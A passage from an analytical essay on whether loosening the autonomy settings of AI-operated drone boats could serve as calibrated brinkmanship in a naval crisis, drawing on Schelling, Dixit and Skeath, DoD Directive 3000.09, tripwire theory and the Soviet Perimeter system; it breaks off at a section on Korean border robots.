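# Adjusting the Autonomy of AI-Operated Forces to Raise or Lower the Shared Risk of War in a Crisis

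## Crisis bargaining, autonomy settings and rules of engagement

Brinkmanship means pressing an opponent to yield by raising the risk of a disaster that would hurt both sides. Most theory about it concerns nuclear weapons. Militaries with AI-run weapons may have another way to raise that risk, because a commander can change how much the weapons are allowed to do without human approval.

Suppose two states claim the same strait. The first has stationed forty armed drone boats across it, and each boat needs approval from an officer on a command ship before it fires. Warships of the second state keep coming closer. On the fourth day, the first government switches the boats from "ask before firing" to "fire unless stopped" and announces the change. A boat now fires at any vessel that meets its criteria for an attacker unless the officer cancels the shot within a few seconds. The first government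 has attacked nobody and still does not want a war, but it has raised the shared risk, meaning the probability that the crisis becomes a war neither side chose. It hopes the added risk will make the second state pull its ships back.

### Why a threat of war is hard to believe

Some threats are inherently credible. Thomas Schelling's example in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book on military threats, was Churchill's promise that the British would fight on the beaches. Nobody supposed that Churchill had first recalculated whether fighting was the right policy. Declaring war on Germany over Poland was different, because a government could have decided otherwise. Threats of this second kind have to be made credible, and the hardest case is a threat to start a mutually ruinous war. If carrying it out would destroy the country that made it, the opponent has good reason to think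 it is a bluff. Charles de Gaulle doubted that the United States would "trade New York for Paris". *Out of the Loop*, a study of automated nuclear threats (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), cites his remark to show that the doubt extends to promises made to allies.

Schelling's answer was "the threat that leaves something to chance", a chapter title in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling 1980, in its later edition). His illustration has two mountain climbers roped together, one of whom wants something from the other. History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* explains that a bare demand may fail, and that a threat to jump fails too, because the other climber knows the rope would take them both down. Schwartz and Horowitz explain that the first climber can instead move closer to the edge or take one foot off the rock, so that a gust of wind could cause a fall he would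 never choose. His partner then has to judge how likely he is to slip while they argue, rather than whether he is willing to die. If avoiding that risk matters more to her than the thing in dispute, she gives in.

The climber on the edge bears the same risk as his partner, so the method works only for someone who can stand the danger longer than the other can. It also needs a source of chance that neither of them fully controls. States have found several. Schwartz and Horowitz mention putting nuclear forces on hair-trigger alert and delegating launch authority to lower-ranking officers who might act on their own. During the Cold War the uncertainty came mostly from people, since a commander might overreach or a third party might force a response. Sacks (2023), in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, adds the weapon's code as a source, because developers can test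 a system only against the situations they thought of, and combat often falls outside them. The drone boats could therefore serve as the loose rock even without nuclear weapons, since one wrong shot in the strait could draw a reply that escalates into a larger war.

### Accidental and inadvertent escalation

A crisis can escalate in two ways without anyone wanting it to. Escalation is accidental when nobody intended the act itself. For example, a boat might fire on a turning frigate because its sensors wrongly register the turn as preparation to attack. Escalation is inadvertent when someone intended the act but not its escalatory effect. The first government might order its boats forward by a mile to show firmness, and the second might take the move for the start of an assault. An opponent may also misread the change of mode, taking an intended warning for the last preparation before an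 attack.

Automated rules blur the distinction because a government can intend a rule without intending every shot fired under it. For example, an AI-operated boat might work perfectly and fire on a warship that met every criterion, at a moment when the government would have held back. This is the most useful kind of danger for brinkmanship because it exists even when the weapon has no technical flaw.

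American policy on these weapons uses a narrower term, "unintended engagement". The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, defines this as force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. The causes of failure it lists include coding errors and poor communications, but also jamming, spoofing and decoys, so an opponent's conduct can raise the risk. The department requires designers to minimise failures, which it explains as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while the mission still succeeds. It therefore accepts some risk in order to have usable weapons, whereas a government practising brinkmanship would loosen a setting in order to increase the risk.

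### What a commander can adjust

Human approval is one of several settings that could change in the strait. The table lists six, with invented values for the drone boats.

| What changes | Tighter | Looser |
|---|---|---|
| Human approval | An officer approves each attack | A boat fires unless an officer stops it, or with nobody able to stop it |
| Permitted targets | One particular flotilla | Any warship of a given class |
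| Area | Within two kilometres of the boats | The whole strait |
| Duration | One hour, after which a boat must ask again | Until further orders |
| Self-defence | Fire only after taking fire | Fire at any vessel whose targeting radar locks on |
| Number deployed | Ten boats, one officer for each | Forty boats, two officers for all of them |

The autonomy setting, in the strict sense, determines which steps of finding, choosing and firing on a target a system may take without human approval. Targets, area, duration and self-defence fall under the rules of engagement, the orders that specify when, where and against whom forces may use force. The number of systems is a deployment decision, but it affects the other settings. Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, warns that if all the systems in a large fleet report to their operators at once, they may exceed what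 the operators and communication links can handle. An officer who can stop a bad shot when watching one boat may be unable to do so in practice when watching twenty in the same mode.

A force can combine a loose autonomy mode with narrow rules of engagement, or a tight mode with broad rules. The crew of the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun on American warships, can set it to track and shoot down incoming missiles automatically because, as Leys notes, the ship could be lost in the seconds spent waiting for approval. In that mode, the gun may fire only at missiles about to hit. Conversely, an officer might approve every shot under orders that allow fire on any enemy vessel in a strait. A human would be fully in control, but the danger of war could be much greater. Observers who hear that a force has "gone autonomous" therefore learn little about the shared risk unless they also know its rules.

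A programmer can also write the rules into the weapon. Sacks describes a naval blockade of uncrewed vessels in a permanent autonomous mode, coded to attack any foreign platform that comes within a set distance. A human captain ordered to keep intruders away can judge whether an approaching ship is attacking, lost or in trouble, but the blockade's software uses distance in place of that judgement. This makes the rule easier to announce and harder to bend. Changing the rules of engagement, which would once have meant sending a signal to captains, now means changing the software, which may introduce faults.

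### The American definitions and the dispute of 2026

Writers on autonomous weapons commonly sort them by a person's position relative to the "loop" of observing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the system attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can step in before the attack. Leys traces the scheme to Human Rights Watch.

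The Pentagon's categories only partly match these. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version of the directive in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), and the department revised it in January 2023. In the 2023 text, an autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Operator-supervised autonomous systems are a subset in which a person can intervene before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous system engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that the revision had dropped "human" before "operator", but this matters little because the glossary defines an operator as a person.

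The definition of a "specific target group" matters more in practice. A particular flotilla counts as one, but a type of ship does not. An operator who selects a flotilla can therefore let a semi-autonomous weapon attack its members without further approval, while permission to attack "any frigate of this class" makes the same weapon autonomous. Because the classification depends on how targets are chosen, a commander could loosen other controls considerably on either kind of weapon without changing its classification.

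American policy requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and a weapon that fires unless stopped can meet this requirement. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) pointed out that the policy does not require a human in the loop, although many people believe it does.

The directive does restrict improvisation. Most autonomous weapons, including those with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. Testing officials can demand extra trials for each new operating state, and changing how a system moves between states may mean retesting the whole system. Engagements must stay within a time and an area consistent with the commander's intentions; otherwise the system must break off or ask for new input. A commander who follows the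 policy in a crisis therefore chooses among modes that already exist. However, the deputy secretary can waive the senior review for urgent military need, and the review does not apply to supervised systems that defend deployed uncrewed vessels against materiel targets (equipment, not people). Drone boats that protect themselves in a contested strait could well fit that exemption, although they would still go through the ordinary approval process.

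A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, gave the defence secretary 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. The memorandum, which Nguyen and Horowitz assessed at the Council on Foreign Relations, also places accountability for military AI within the chain of command rather than with outside regulators. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the secretary to warn against a hurried rewrite that shortened testing or curtailed commanders' judgement over the use of force. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep lethal force under human authority (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* described the Senate language's path through Congress as uncertain. The House version was less detailed and directed the Pentagon to make the update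 itself.

Part of the argument is about what the term "autonomous weapons" should cover. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, complains that people use it for several different things, and wants the existing definitions tightened. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, in *Defining Autonomy* (CSIS, 2026), want to extend them. They argue that officials still apply the term to the drone or the munition, while software of the kind that already coordinates drones in Ukraine is taking over combining sensor data and assigning targets. They would count any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, including software that directs a whole force.

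Their point applies to the strait. If the command ship's software picks the targets and the officer merely confirms them, the human share of the decision has shrunk even though each boat is still in "ask before firing" mode. A government could raise the risk at that level without changing any boat's setting, and could do so without noticing. The practical stakes are growing. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on a plan to bring the American military's scattered drone efforts under one headquarters, with initial operations due by 1 October 2027.

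### Is there a scale at all?

In reports from 2012 and 2016, which Leys summarises, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, rejected the idea that autonomy has a level that can be turned up or down. The board considered both categories and sliding scales of human control unhelpful, because they draw attention to the computer and away from its collaboration with the operator. It preferred to describe autonomy as an "explicit allocation of cognitive functions and responsibilities" between the two. That allocation differs between parts of a mission and shifts while the mission is under way. Leys gives the example of a fighter pilot with robotic wingmen. Software recommends to a commander where to send the aircraft, and the wingmen separately handle part of the flying and fighting, so no single number describes how autonomous the formation is. Similarly, one of the drone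 boats may steer and track by itself all day but ask before firing. If jamming then cuts its link to the officer, its behaviour depends on a default that someone wrote months earlier.

The objection rules out setting the risk to a precise numerical level. It is a weaker objection to raising or lowering the risk in controlled steps, because a threat of this kind requires that levels of risk can be ranked, even if levels of autonomy cannot. If the government changes only the approval rule, both sides can reasonably agree on which posture is more dangerous. Postures that differ in several ways are harder to rank. Forty boats that need approval may be safer or more dangerous than ten that do not, and widening the area while narrowing the targets could raise or lower the risk. Events can also shift the division of tasks without an order from anyone, which changes the risk even though neither side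 has sent a signal.

### Three views and where they part

One view holds that autonomy can work as a graded threat, with each loosening of the settings adding a little to the shared risk until the opponent yields. The theory of brinkmanship provides the formal conditions for this. Another view, close to Sacks's, is that autonomous weapons deter best as a tripwire, a system that responds automatically and predictably when an opponent crosses a stated line. Sceptics of both think that adjusting autonomy in a crisis adds danger but no leverage. The disagreement is over whether small changes in autonomy make small changes in risk, whether decision-makers use the settings this way, whether an adversary could see the changes, whether it would yield if it saw them, and whether the settings could be turned back down afterwards.

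## The case that autonomy can work as a graded threat

A government that switches its drone boats to "fire unless stopped" threatens a chance of war, which is a much smaller threat than war itself. Dixit and Skeath explain in their textbook chapter *Brinkmanship* that a threatener wants the smallest threat that will work, because the opponent may defy it and the threatener would then have to carry it out, or the disaster may happen by mistake even after the opponent has complied. If the only available threat is enormous, the threatener can reduce it by threatening only a chance of the disaster.

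Schelling applied this reasoning to conventional forces as well as nuclear ones. *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (Schram 2025) opens with a passage from his *Arms and Influence* (1966), which argues that a main consequence of limited war, and potentially a main purpose, is to raise the risk of a larger one. If so, the value of forty drone boats to the government that sent them depends on how much they raise that risk as well as on whether they could hold the strait.

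### The workable range

A threat of this kind has to carry enough risk to influence the target, but not so much that the threatener is unwilling to make it. The risk levels that meet both conditions form the workable range.

Let q be the probability that the crisis ends in disaster if the target refuses to yield. Yielding costs the target c_T, and disaster costs it D_T. The target yields if holding out has the larger expected cost:

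q × D_T > c_T, so q must be above c_T / D_T.

The threatener does not know what kind of target it faces. Let p be the probability that the target will not yield. If the target does yield, the threatener gains G. If it does not, the threatener runs the risk q of losing D_S. The gamble is worth taking if

(1 − p) × G > p × q × D_S, so q must be below (1 − p) × G / (p × D_S).

Suppose that in the strait the target would lose 4 units by backing down, the threatener would gain 4 by winning, and each would lose 100 in a war. The threatener thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the target will not yield. The lower limit on the risk is then 4/100, or 4%, and the upper limit is (0.75 × 4) / (0.25 × 100), or 12%. A 2% risk of war would not make the target yield. A 20% risk would make most targets yield, but the threatener would do better to make no threat.

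The range depends heavily on p, as the same invented numbers show:

| Chance that the target will not yield | Risk needed to move the target | Most risk the threatener accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | above 4% | 36% |
| 25% | above 4% | 12% |
| 40% | above 4% | 6% |
| 50% | above 4% | 4%, so the range vanishes |

The upper limit falls fast as p rises because the gain becomes less likely and the loss more likely. The threat can still work, though, if war would hurt the threatener more than the target. If the threatener lost 150 in a war and the target lost 100, a range of 4% to 8% would remain at p = 25%. Slantchev (2014) makes the same point about credible threats in general in the lecture notes *National Security Strategy*.

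Dixit and Skeath call the lower limit the effectiveness condition and the upper limit the acceptability condition, and they work out both for the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. They describe the payoffs as rough guesses. Compared with keeping the missiles in Cuba unopposed, the Soviet Union is 6 units worse off if it withdraws them and 10 worse off if there is war. Compared with accepting the missiles, the United States is 3 units better off if the Soviets withdraw and 8 worse off if there is war. The formulas above then give a lower limit of 60%, and no threat meets both conditions once p exceeds about 0.38. A threat of certain war would have been acceptable to Kennedy only if p was below 0.27, so between 0.27 and 0.38 only a probabilistic threat could meet both conditions. Kennedy put the chance that the blockade would lead to war "between one out of three and even", which Dixit and Skeath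 treat as his estimate of p. Only the lower end of that estimate, from about 0.33 to 0.38, falls in the range where a probabilistic threat could work.

A 60% chance of nuclear war sounds absurdly high as a minimum. It comes from payoffs that make war less than twice as bad for the Soviet Union as a humiliating withdrawal. In the strait example, war is twenty-five times as bad as yielding, so a risk of a few per cent is enough. The Cuban exercise is more useful for showing the structure of the problem than for its figures.

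Cuba is also weaker evidence for the method than its fame suggests. By Dixit and Skeath's own account, the Soviet leadership had decided before Kennedy announced the blockade that it would not let the crisis lead to war, and Kennedy's final offer included a private promise to remove American missiles from Turkey. Reiter, whose book on Schelling's ideas Gleditsch summarises, found essentially no historical cases in which brinkmanship led to successful coercion. The case therefore depends heavily on the formal argument.

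### Why small steps help

No government in a crisis knows these values. Suppose, as Dixit and Skeath do, that Kennedy believed p was 0.35 and chose a risk of 0.65, safely below his upper limit of 0.70. If an aggressive general then exceeded his orders, the real risk might be 0.80, which is above that limit. If the Soviets minded humiliation slightly more than Kennedy's experts supposed, the lower limit would rise from 0.60 to 0.70, which is above the risk he chose.

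They advise approaching the range from below, starting with a fairly safe step and raising the risk until one side gives way. Kennedy's television speech announcing the blockade might have carried about a 1% risk of war. The start of the blockade carried more, and leaking plans for air strikes would have carried more still. After any step, the target can yield, and the threatener can study the reaction or abandon the attempt. However, war could break out before either side backs down.

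Robert Powell developed much of the formal theory of this process, some of it in *The dynamics of nuclear brinkmanship*, a chapter of his 1990 book on deterrence. Raising the risk in small steps makes each decision more credible, because a government that would never choose a ruinous war might well choose another small chance of one.

*A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments* (Schwarz and Sonin, 2004) offers an explanation of why even a small chance of war can be an effective threat. In its model, an aggressor demands continuing payments from a victim, and war would hurt both. If the aggressor can choose only between peace and all-out war, the victim pays nothing, because the aggressor would never choose war. If the aggressor can also take a visible action that has a small chance of starting a war, it can extract almost as much as the victim would lose in one. Whenever the payments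 stop, the aggressor repeats the action until they resume. It has a reason to do so each time, because a victim that got away with one refusal would never pay again.

This works only if the aggressor prefers the gamble (a small chance of war and a large chance of renewed payments) to receiving nothing from then on. Dixit and Skeath assume that the threatener commits itself in advance, as if spinning the cylinder of a revolver. Schwarz and Sonin's aggressor makes no such commitment, because each step is worth taking when the time comes.

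Suppose that each day in the looser mode carries a 1% chance of war. Under the invented values above, another day adds 1 unit to the threatener's expected losses, while a concession would gain it 4. It can believably continue if it thinks the target is close to yielding. The target would lose 4 by giving in and only 1, on average, by waiting a day, so one day can move it only as evidence that more will follow. Four days add up to a risk of about 3.9%, so a target that expects the threatener to give up by then should wait. Five days add up to 4.9%, and a target that expects at least five should yield at once. The threatener could accept a plan of up to twelve days before the total risk passed its 12% limit.

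Schwarz and Sonin illustrate the idea with Eon de Beaumont, an eighteenth-century French diplomat in London who held copies of Louis XV's secret correspondence, including preparations for an invasion of Britain. Publishing all of it would have ruined d'Eon along with the king's plans, and the court dismissed d'Eon's demands as ridiculous. D'Eon then published a pamphlet with a few fragments and hints about the rest. The king granted d'Eon an allowance and permission to stay in England.

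They also conclude that a nuclear arsenal is a poor tool for extracting concessions because a state cannot easily divide the threat, whereas it can use conventional forces a little at a time. That favours AI-operated conventional forces, which offer smaller steps than a nuclear alert. But the model has many equilibria, including one in which the victim never pays, so it shows that divisible threats can work but not how often they will. It also assumes that both sides see every action, which is a strong assumption when the action is a change of mode in a boat's software.

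The threatener should also revise its plans each time the target refuses. Suppose that half of the targets that would ever yield do so within five days. If the target is still holding out after the fifth day, the chance that it will never yield has risen from 25% to 40%, and the most risk the threatener should accept from then on has fallen from 12% to 6%. The seven days left in its twelve-day plan would carry a risk of about 6.8%, so a government that kept loosening its settings on a fixed schedule would be accepting too much risk.

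In *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, Powell found that the more determined state may lose when neither state knows the other's resolve. Greater resolve can even make a state less likely to prevail, and reducing misperception can make a crisis less stable. A government that is sure it cares more about the strait than its rival does therefore cannot assume it will win a contest in risk.

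### Why autonomy looks suited to the role

Losing control in a crisis is easy, but Dixit and Skeath point out that losing it "in a controlled way" is difficult. Their account of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis shows how little Kennedy controlled the sources of risk on his own side. The political leadership wanted a soft blockade, but the Navy mostly followed its standard procedures. General Curtis LeMay, without the president's knowledge, ordered nuclear bombers to fly past their usual turnaround points, where Soviet radar would detect them. On the Soviet side, a deputy standing in for the commander in Cuba gave the order to shoot down an American U-2 spy plane. These actions made the danger real and therefore believable, but Kennedy could not have lowered it slightly by having LeMay do less.

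An autonomy setting seems to provide both a risk of war and a way to control it. A boat that fires by its own criteria leaves the outcome partly to chance, and a commander can change its mode by order. The commander can also start small, by loosening the approval rule on five boats for an hour, and then go further. The threat can be real even if every officer follows instructions. All this assumes that small changes in the settings make small changes in risk, which is a separate question. Another is whether officials would use the settings this way, which the research organisation RAND has explored in a wargame.

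Autonomy also discourages stalling. A demand that an opponent undo something it has already done needs a deadline, or the opponent can wait. Kennedy's speech set none, and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, soon warned that "a plateau here is the most dangerous thing". But when a deadline expires, the threatener must either act or lose face. Boats in a loose mode make delay dangerous without a deadline. Each day they have some chance, called the hazard rate, of setting off unintended escalation, so the total risk grows for as long as the opponent holds out.

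Schram's formal model describes a war between nuclear powers that can end conventionally or in a nuclear exchange. Each ending has a daily hazard rate, and the nuclear rate is higher when launch decisions are more decentralised or more automated. The chance of a nuclear ending is the nuclear rate divided by the sum of the two rates. If the nuclear rate is 0.1% a day and the conventional rate is 4% (both invented figures), the chance is about 2.4%. Doubling the nuclear rate raises it to about 4.8%. Schram is modelling nuclear launch in a war already under way, but the arithmetic also fits a crisis that diplomacy might settle on any given day. The same autonomy setting produces more total risk in a long crisis than in a short one, so a commander who controls the setting but not the length of the crisis controls only part of the risk.

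Sacks argues that openly switching a weapon to autonomous operation can also show determination, because the decision to fire no longer rests with a person who might hesitate. Schwartz and Horowitz make a similar point about automated nuclear launch, observing that a computer doesn't factor in the harm of a war unless it is programmed to. Their argument is strongest for a system that nobody can stop, but a graded threat also needs intermediate settings in which an officer can still cancel some shots.

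Older models of brinkmanship gave almost no role to military strength. Powell (2015), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, added a trade-off that leaders had faced in actual crises, in which using more force also raises the risk of disaster. In his model, a challenger uses less force when the defender is likely to be more resolved. When each addition of force brings more risk, conflict also becomes less likely at high levels of violence and more likely at low levels. For drone boats, this would mean fewer major battles and more skirmishes.

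Unlike sending another squadron, letting boats fire without waiting for an officer's approval seems to add mainly risk, not force. But the boats would also shoot sooner and may fight better, so the target might think the threatener is preparing to win a battle when it meant to create a shared danger.

A state with enough conventional strength may prefer to keep the risk down. *Threading the Needle* (2025) starts from the same trade-off and argues that a challenger can coerce a nuclear-armed opponent by threatening a limited conventional success, if it has an option that can succeed without crossing the escalation thresholds it wants to respect. A government that could take the disputed waters this way would have less use for loose autonomy settings, because brinkmanship suits a state that cannot get what it wants by fighting at an acceptable level.

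Extra risk can also weaken the side that creates it. In Schram's model, a greater danger of nuclear escalation makes war worse for a challenger, which helps deterrence. But it also makes war worse for the defender, and so makes the defender less willing to fight. The defender may then need larger conventional forces to convince the challenger that it will resist. Giving AI-operated boats more autonomy would therefore help most if the challenger already believed that the defender would resist.

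### The choice that remains with people

A mistaken shot by a drone boat would not start a war by itself, because unless a state has already built a doomsday machine, its leaders must still decide how to respond. Pauly and McDermott (2023) argue in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* that theorists since Schelling have overlooked this decision. Schelling pictured the brink as a slope on which a climber might slip all the way down. Pauly and McDermott describe ledges, where a climber who falls may be hurt but can still choose whether to climb back up. The loss of the U-2 over Cuba was one such fall, and Kennedy did not retaliate for it.

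The risk q in the formulas therefore has two parts, the chance of a serious incident and the chance that leaders turn the incident into a war. If the drone boats create a 20% chance of an incident, and an incident has a 30% chance of leading to war, the shared risk is 6%, which is inside the workable range of the example. If cautious leaders cut that 30% to 10%, the shared risk falls to 2%, and the target has no reason to yield. A commander who gives the boats more autonomy directly changes only the chance of an incident.

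If leaders on both sides would always stop short of a ruinous war, an incident would not create a risk of one, and the threat would fail. Powell raised this objection in 1985, in a passage that Pauly and McDermott quote, writing that the threat that leaves something to chance relies on "a particular irrational act". Pauly and McDermott reply that leaders are not reliably rational under attack. Anger makes people more willing to take risks and more confident of winning, while fear makes them more cautious. Leaders may want revenge, and they tend to see an adversary's actions as more centrally planned than they are. Neither government can be sure how the other will react to the death of its sailors, or even how it will react itself. On this account, people's continuing power to choose is a source of the danger, and the threat can work even though nobody has handed the decision for war to a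 machine.

Pauly and McDermott divide the sources of risk into accidents, failures of self-control, and failures to control others. One shot in the strait could involve all three. The boat misreads a turning frigate and fires, the captain of the next frigate fires back without asking his capital, and two governments then decide what to do while angry and short of time. Pauly and McDermott developed their argument for crises between states with secure nuclear arsenals, and warn that it may not hold elsewhere. Incidents at sea between conventional forces probably cause less dread, which would reduce the risk from failures of self-control.

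Pauly and McDermott note that leaders can make an incident more likely by raising alert levels, delegating authority, or moving forces closer to the enemy. Schelling's purest example from international affairs was a fighter pilot "buzzing" another aircraft by flying dangerously close. Changing the approval rule for a drone boat resembles ordering a pilot to buzz, except that software takes the pilot's place.

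The threat also needs a believable promise that the danger will stop if the opponent complies. In 1969 President Nixon tried to frighten North Vietnam by appearing unstable, and sent eighteen nuclear-armed bombers towards Soviet airspace to make this more convincing. The North Vietnamese recognised the manipulation and did not give in. Pauly and McDermott add that the pretence might have failed even if the North Vietnamese had believed it, because a target has no reason to concede to a madman who may attack anyway. Dixit and Skeath likewise say that a threatener who creates a risk must be able to "go into reverse" and remove the danger quickly once the opponent complies.

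Here an autonomy setting looks better than a reputation for madness, since the officer who loosened it can tighten it again. But tightening it has to remove almost all of the risk. Suppose a 1% chance of war remains after the target yields, perhaps because some boats are slow to receive the new order. In the strait example with p at 25%, the target then yields only if the risk of holding out is above 5%. The threatener would also bear the leftover risk, so the highest risk from a holdout that it will accept falls from 12% to 9%. If the leftover risk is 2%, the two limits meet at 6% and no workable range remains.

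## The case for a fixed automatic response instead of graded risk

A graded threat keeps the opponent in danger until it yields, whereas a tripwire endangers the opponent only if it does one particular thing. In the strait, the first government could announce that its drone boats will fire only at foreign warships that come within two kilometres, and then remove the officer's power to cancel the shot. A captain who stayed three kilometres away would run almost no risk, however long the crisis lasted, but one who came within a kilometre could expect to lose the ship.

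The threat depends on the difference between those two risks. If crossing the line leads to war with probability q₁ and staying back leads to war with probability q₀, the target stays back when

(q₁ − q₀) × D_T > c_T,

where D_T and c_T are again the target's losses from war and from giving way. Loose autonomy settings raise q₀, because some danger tends to remain after the target complies. A perfect tripwire would bring q₀ close to zero and make q₁ as high as possible.

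### Tying hands

In political science, "tying hands" means making a threat believable by making it costly or impossible to back out later. Reiter (2025), in the *Introduction* to his book on the subject, compares it to Odysseus tying himself to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Schelling's advice for making a ruinous threat believable was to "leave as little room as possible for judgment or discretion".

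Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished tying hands from sinking costs. A government sinks costs when it pays for something in advance, such as mobilising troops. It ties its hands when it arranges to suffer later if it backs down, usually because its own public would punish it for breaking its word. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war, and they never bluff with either kind of signal. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, showed that bluffing becomes possible once a model lets mobilisation both sink costs and tie hands. Mobilisation sinks costs because the money is spent whatever happens, and it ties hands because it improves the chance of winning a war. Forty drone boats have both effects, so the second state cannot be sure from their presence alone that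 the first would fight.

A leader who fears public anger can still back down and put up with it. An automated response is supposed to remove that choice. Schwartz and Horowitz compare it to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the car can no longer swerve, so only the other driver can prevent the crash. Software that fires at two kilometres, whatever the consequences, is meant to leave a government similarly unable to back down.

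People would still design an automatic response system and switch it on, and they might be able to override it. The opponent therefore has to judge whether the leader has really given up control, instead of whether the leader would dare to fire. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) point out in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that a government has an incentive to lie about this, since a false claim of automation could bring the leverage without the danger. The government would also be unlikely to prove its claim by sharing the source code, because an enemy might find a weakness in it. In their survey experiments, automating nuclear threats made them modestly more persuasive, though the gains were somewhat inconsistent.

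### Sacks's naval blockade

Sacks applies this reasoning to his uncrewed naval blockade. An aggressor is advancing on it in crewed ships, and the defender has tried to tell the aggressor that the blockading vessels are in autonomous mode. The outcome depends on predictable lethality, meaning that the weapons reliably carry out their rule as intended, and on whether the defender has effectively signalled this to the aggressor.

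| | Signal gets through | Signal does not get through |
|---|---|---|
| **Weapons are predictable** | Tripwire deterrence: both sides know where the line is and what will happen there | Single-side uncertainty: the defender knows the weapons work, but the aggressor has to guess |
| **Weapons are unpredictable** | Tripwire bluff: the aggressor believes in a reliability that the weapons lack | Brinkmanship deterrence: neither side knows how the blockade will react |

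Sacks ranks tripwire deterrence as the most stable outcome because it leaves the least private information, meaning knowledge that one side has and the other lacks. An aggressor that understands the blockade will cross the line only if it is willing to accept the consequences. Under single-side uncertainty, it might cross because it wrongly expects the weapons to fail. A tripwire bluff holds only while the aggressor does not know about the weapons' faults. If it starts to doubt the weapons, it has a reason to call the bluff and escalate. In the brinkmanship case, the blockade might let a warship through or fire on one that never reached the line.

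Schelling's climber at the edge of the cliff uses uncertainty to frighten the opponent, while Sacks treats uncertainty mostly as a defect that the defender can repair. More and better training data can make the weapons predictable, which turns the brinkmanship case into single-side uncertainty. Letting the opponent watch realistic tests can then turn this into tripwire deterrence. Sacks therefore recommends open testing, even though it lets rivals study the technology. He also expects states to practise more deception, so that their enemies cannot trust their own training data.

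Predictability also has a military disadvantage. Leys argues that a perfectly predictable autonomous weapon would be vulnerable to a more adaptable enemy. If the drone boats fire at two kilometres in every test, the second state can assemble its fleet just outside that distance, or send in cheap decoys until the boats run out of ammunition.

Sacks accepts that unpredictability can sometimes deter, because an attacker may hold back for fear of an unknown capability. He thinks it is more useful across a whole campaign, where a state can reveal one new weapon in an exercise and let its rival suppose it is hiding better ones. He also cites a 2013 report from China's Academy of Military Science, which argued that unpredictable concepts and doctrine strengthen deterrence. Chinese planners might therefore not share his preference for making everything clear.

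Sacks's framework rests on reasoning, without historical cases or data, and it ranks outcomes by stability, not by how much they would extract from an opponent. Its version of brinkmanship is also weak. Schelling's climber wants his partner to see how loose the rock is, but in Sacks's brinkmanship case the signal has failed too. A government that openly admitted its boats were unreliable would not fit any of the four boxes, because the signal in the framework is a claim of reliability. Sacks gives good reasons to prefer a clear tripwire to a confused blockade, but his argument is less persuasive against a risk that both sides understand.

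### Perimeter, a response switched on in a crisis

The nearest historical precedent is the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, often called Dead Hand, which was meant to guarantee nuclear retaliation if an attack killed the leadership. On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles launched 40 minutes apart. Blair (1993) explained the launches in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, drawing on interviews with the system's designers and operators.

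The general staff first sent a radio station near Moscow a "fail deadly" message, which contained part of the codes that unlock the missiles and allowed the station to act on its own. In a real war, if the station's instruments detected both a break in communications with the general staff and nuclear explosions nearby, its equipment would compose a launch order and send it to communications rockets. These rockets would fly over the missile fields for about half an hour and signal the missiles to fire without help from local crews. In the 1984 exercise, one of them relayed the order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to a test area in Kamchatka.

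People controlled whether Perimeter was switched on, and its response depended on fixed conditions. Accounts differ on how automatic that response was. Blair wrote that a small team carried out mechanical procedures and machines did the rest. Schwartz and Horowitz describe a system that passed launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker.

Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, says that nobody knows how much freedom the operators had. But he cites Soviet documents on a 1980s proposal to activate a fully automatic mode during a "threatening period" and notify the adversary. The first government does almost exactly this when it loosens its drone boats' setting and announces the change. The proposal did not win enough support among the leadership, and the documents show that the system never operated in that mode. Podvig warns that the Soviet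 record is fragmentary, but on this point the documents are better evidence than Blair's interviews. Reiter (2025), in *Leaders without Reason and Machines without Souls*, a later chapter of the same book, concludes that no state has given a computer the power to start a war, and includes Perimeter in that judgement.

Perimeter may also have been meant to restrain the Soviet side itself, as two Soviet sources say in a *Wired* article quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*. Leaders who knew that retaliation was certain had less reason to launch early on an uncertain warning. According to Podvig, the Soviet Union did not try to explain its command procedures to the United States. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019) recalls the joke in Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* that a doomsday machine is pointless if its owner keeps it secret. Perimeter is good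 evidence that a state can build an automatic response and leave it off until a crisis, but not that switching one on would make an opponent back down.

### Robots on the Korean border

Older tripwires were soldiers. Sacks gives the example of the brigade the United States sent to West Berlin in 1961. Schelling observed that a small American garrison could not stop an invasion, but its soldiers could die, and their deaths would make it very hard for Washington to stay out of the war.

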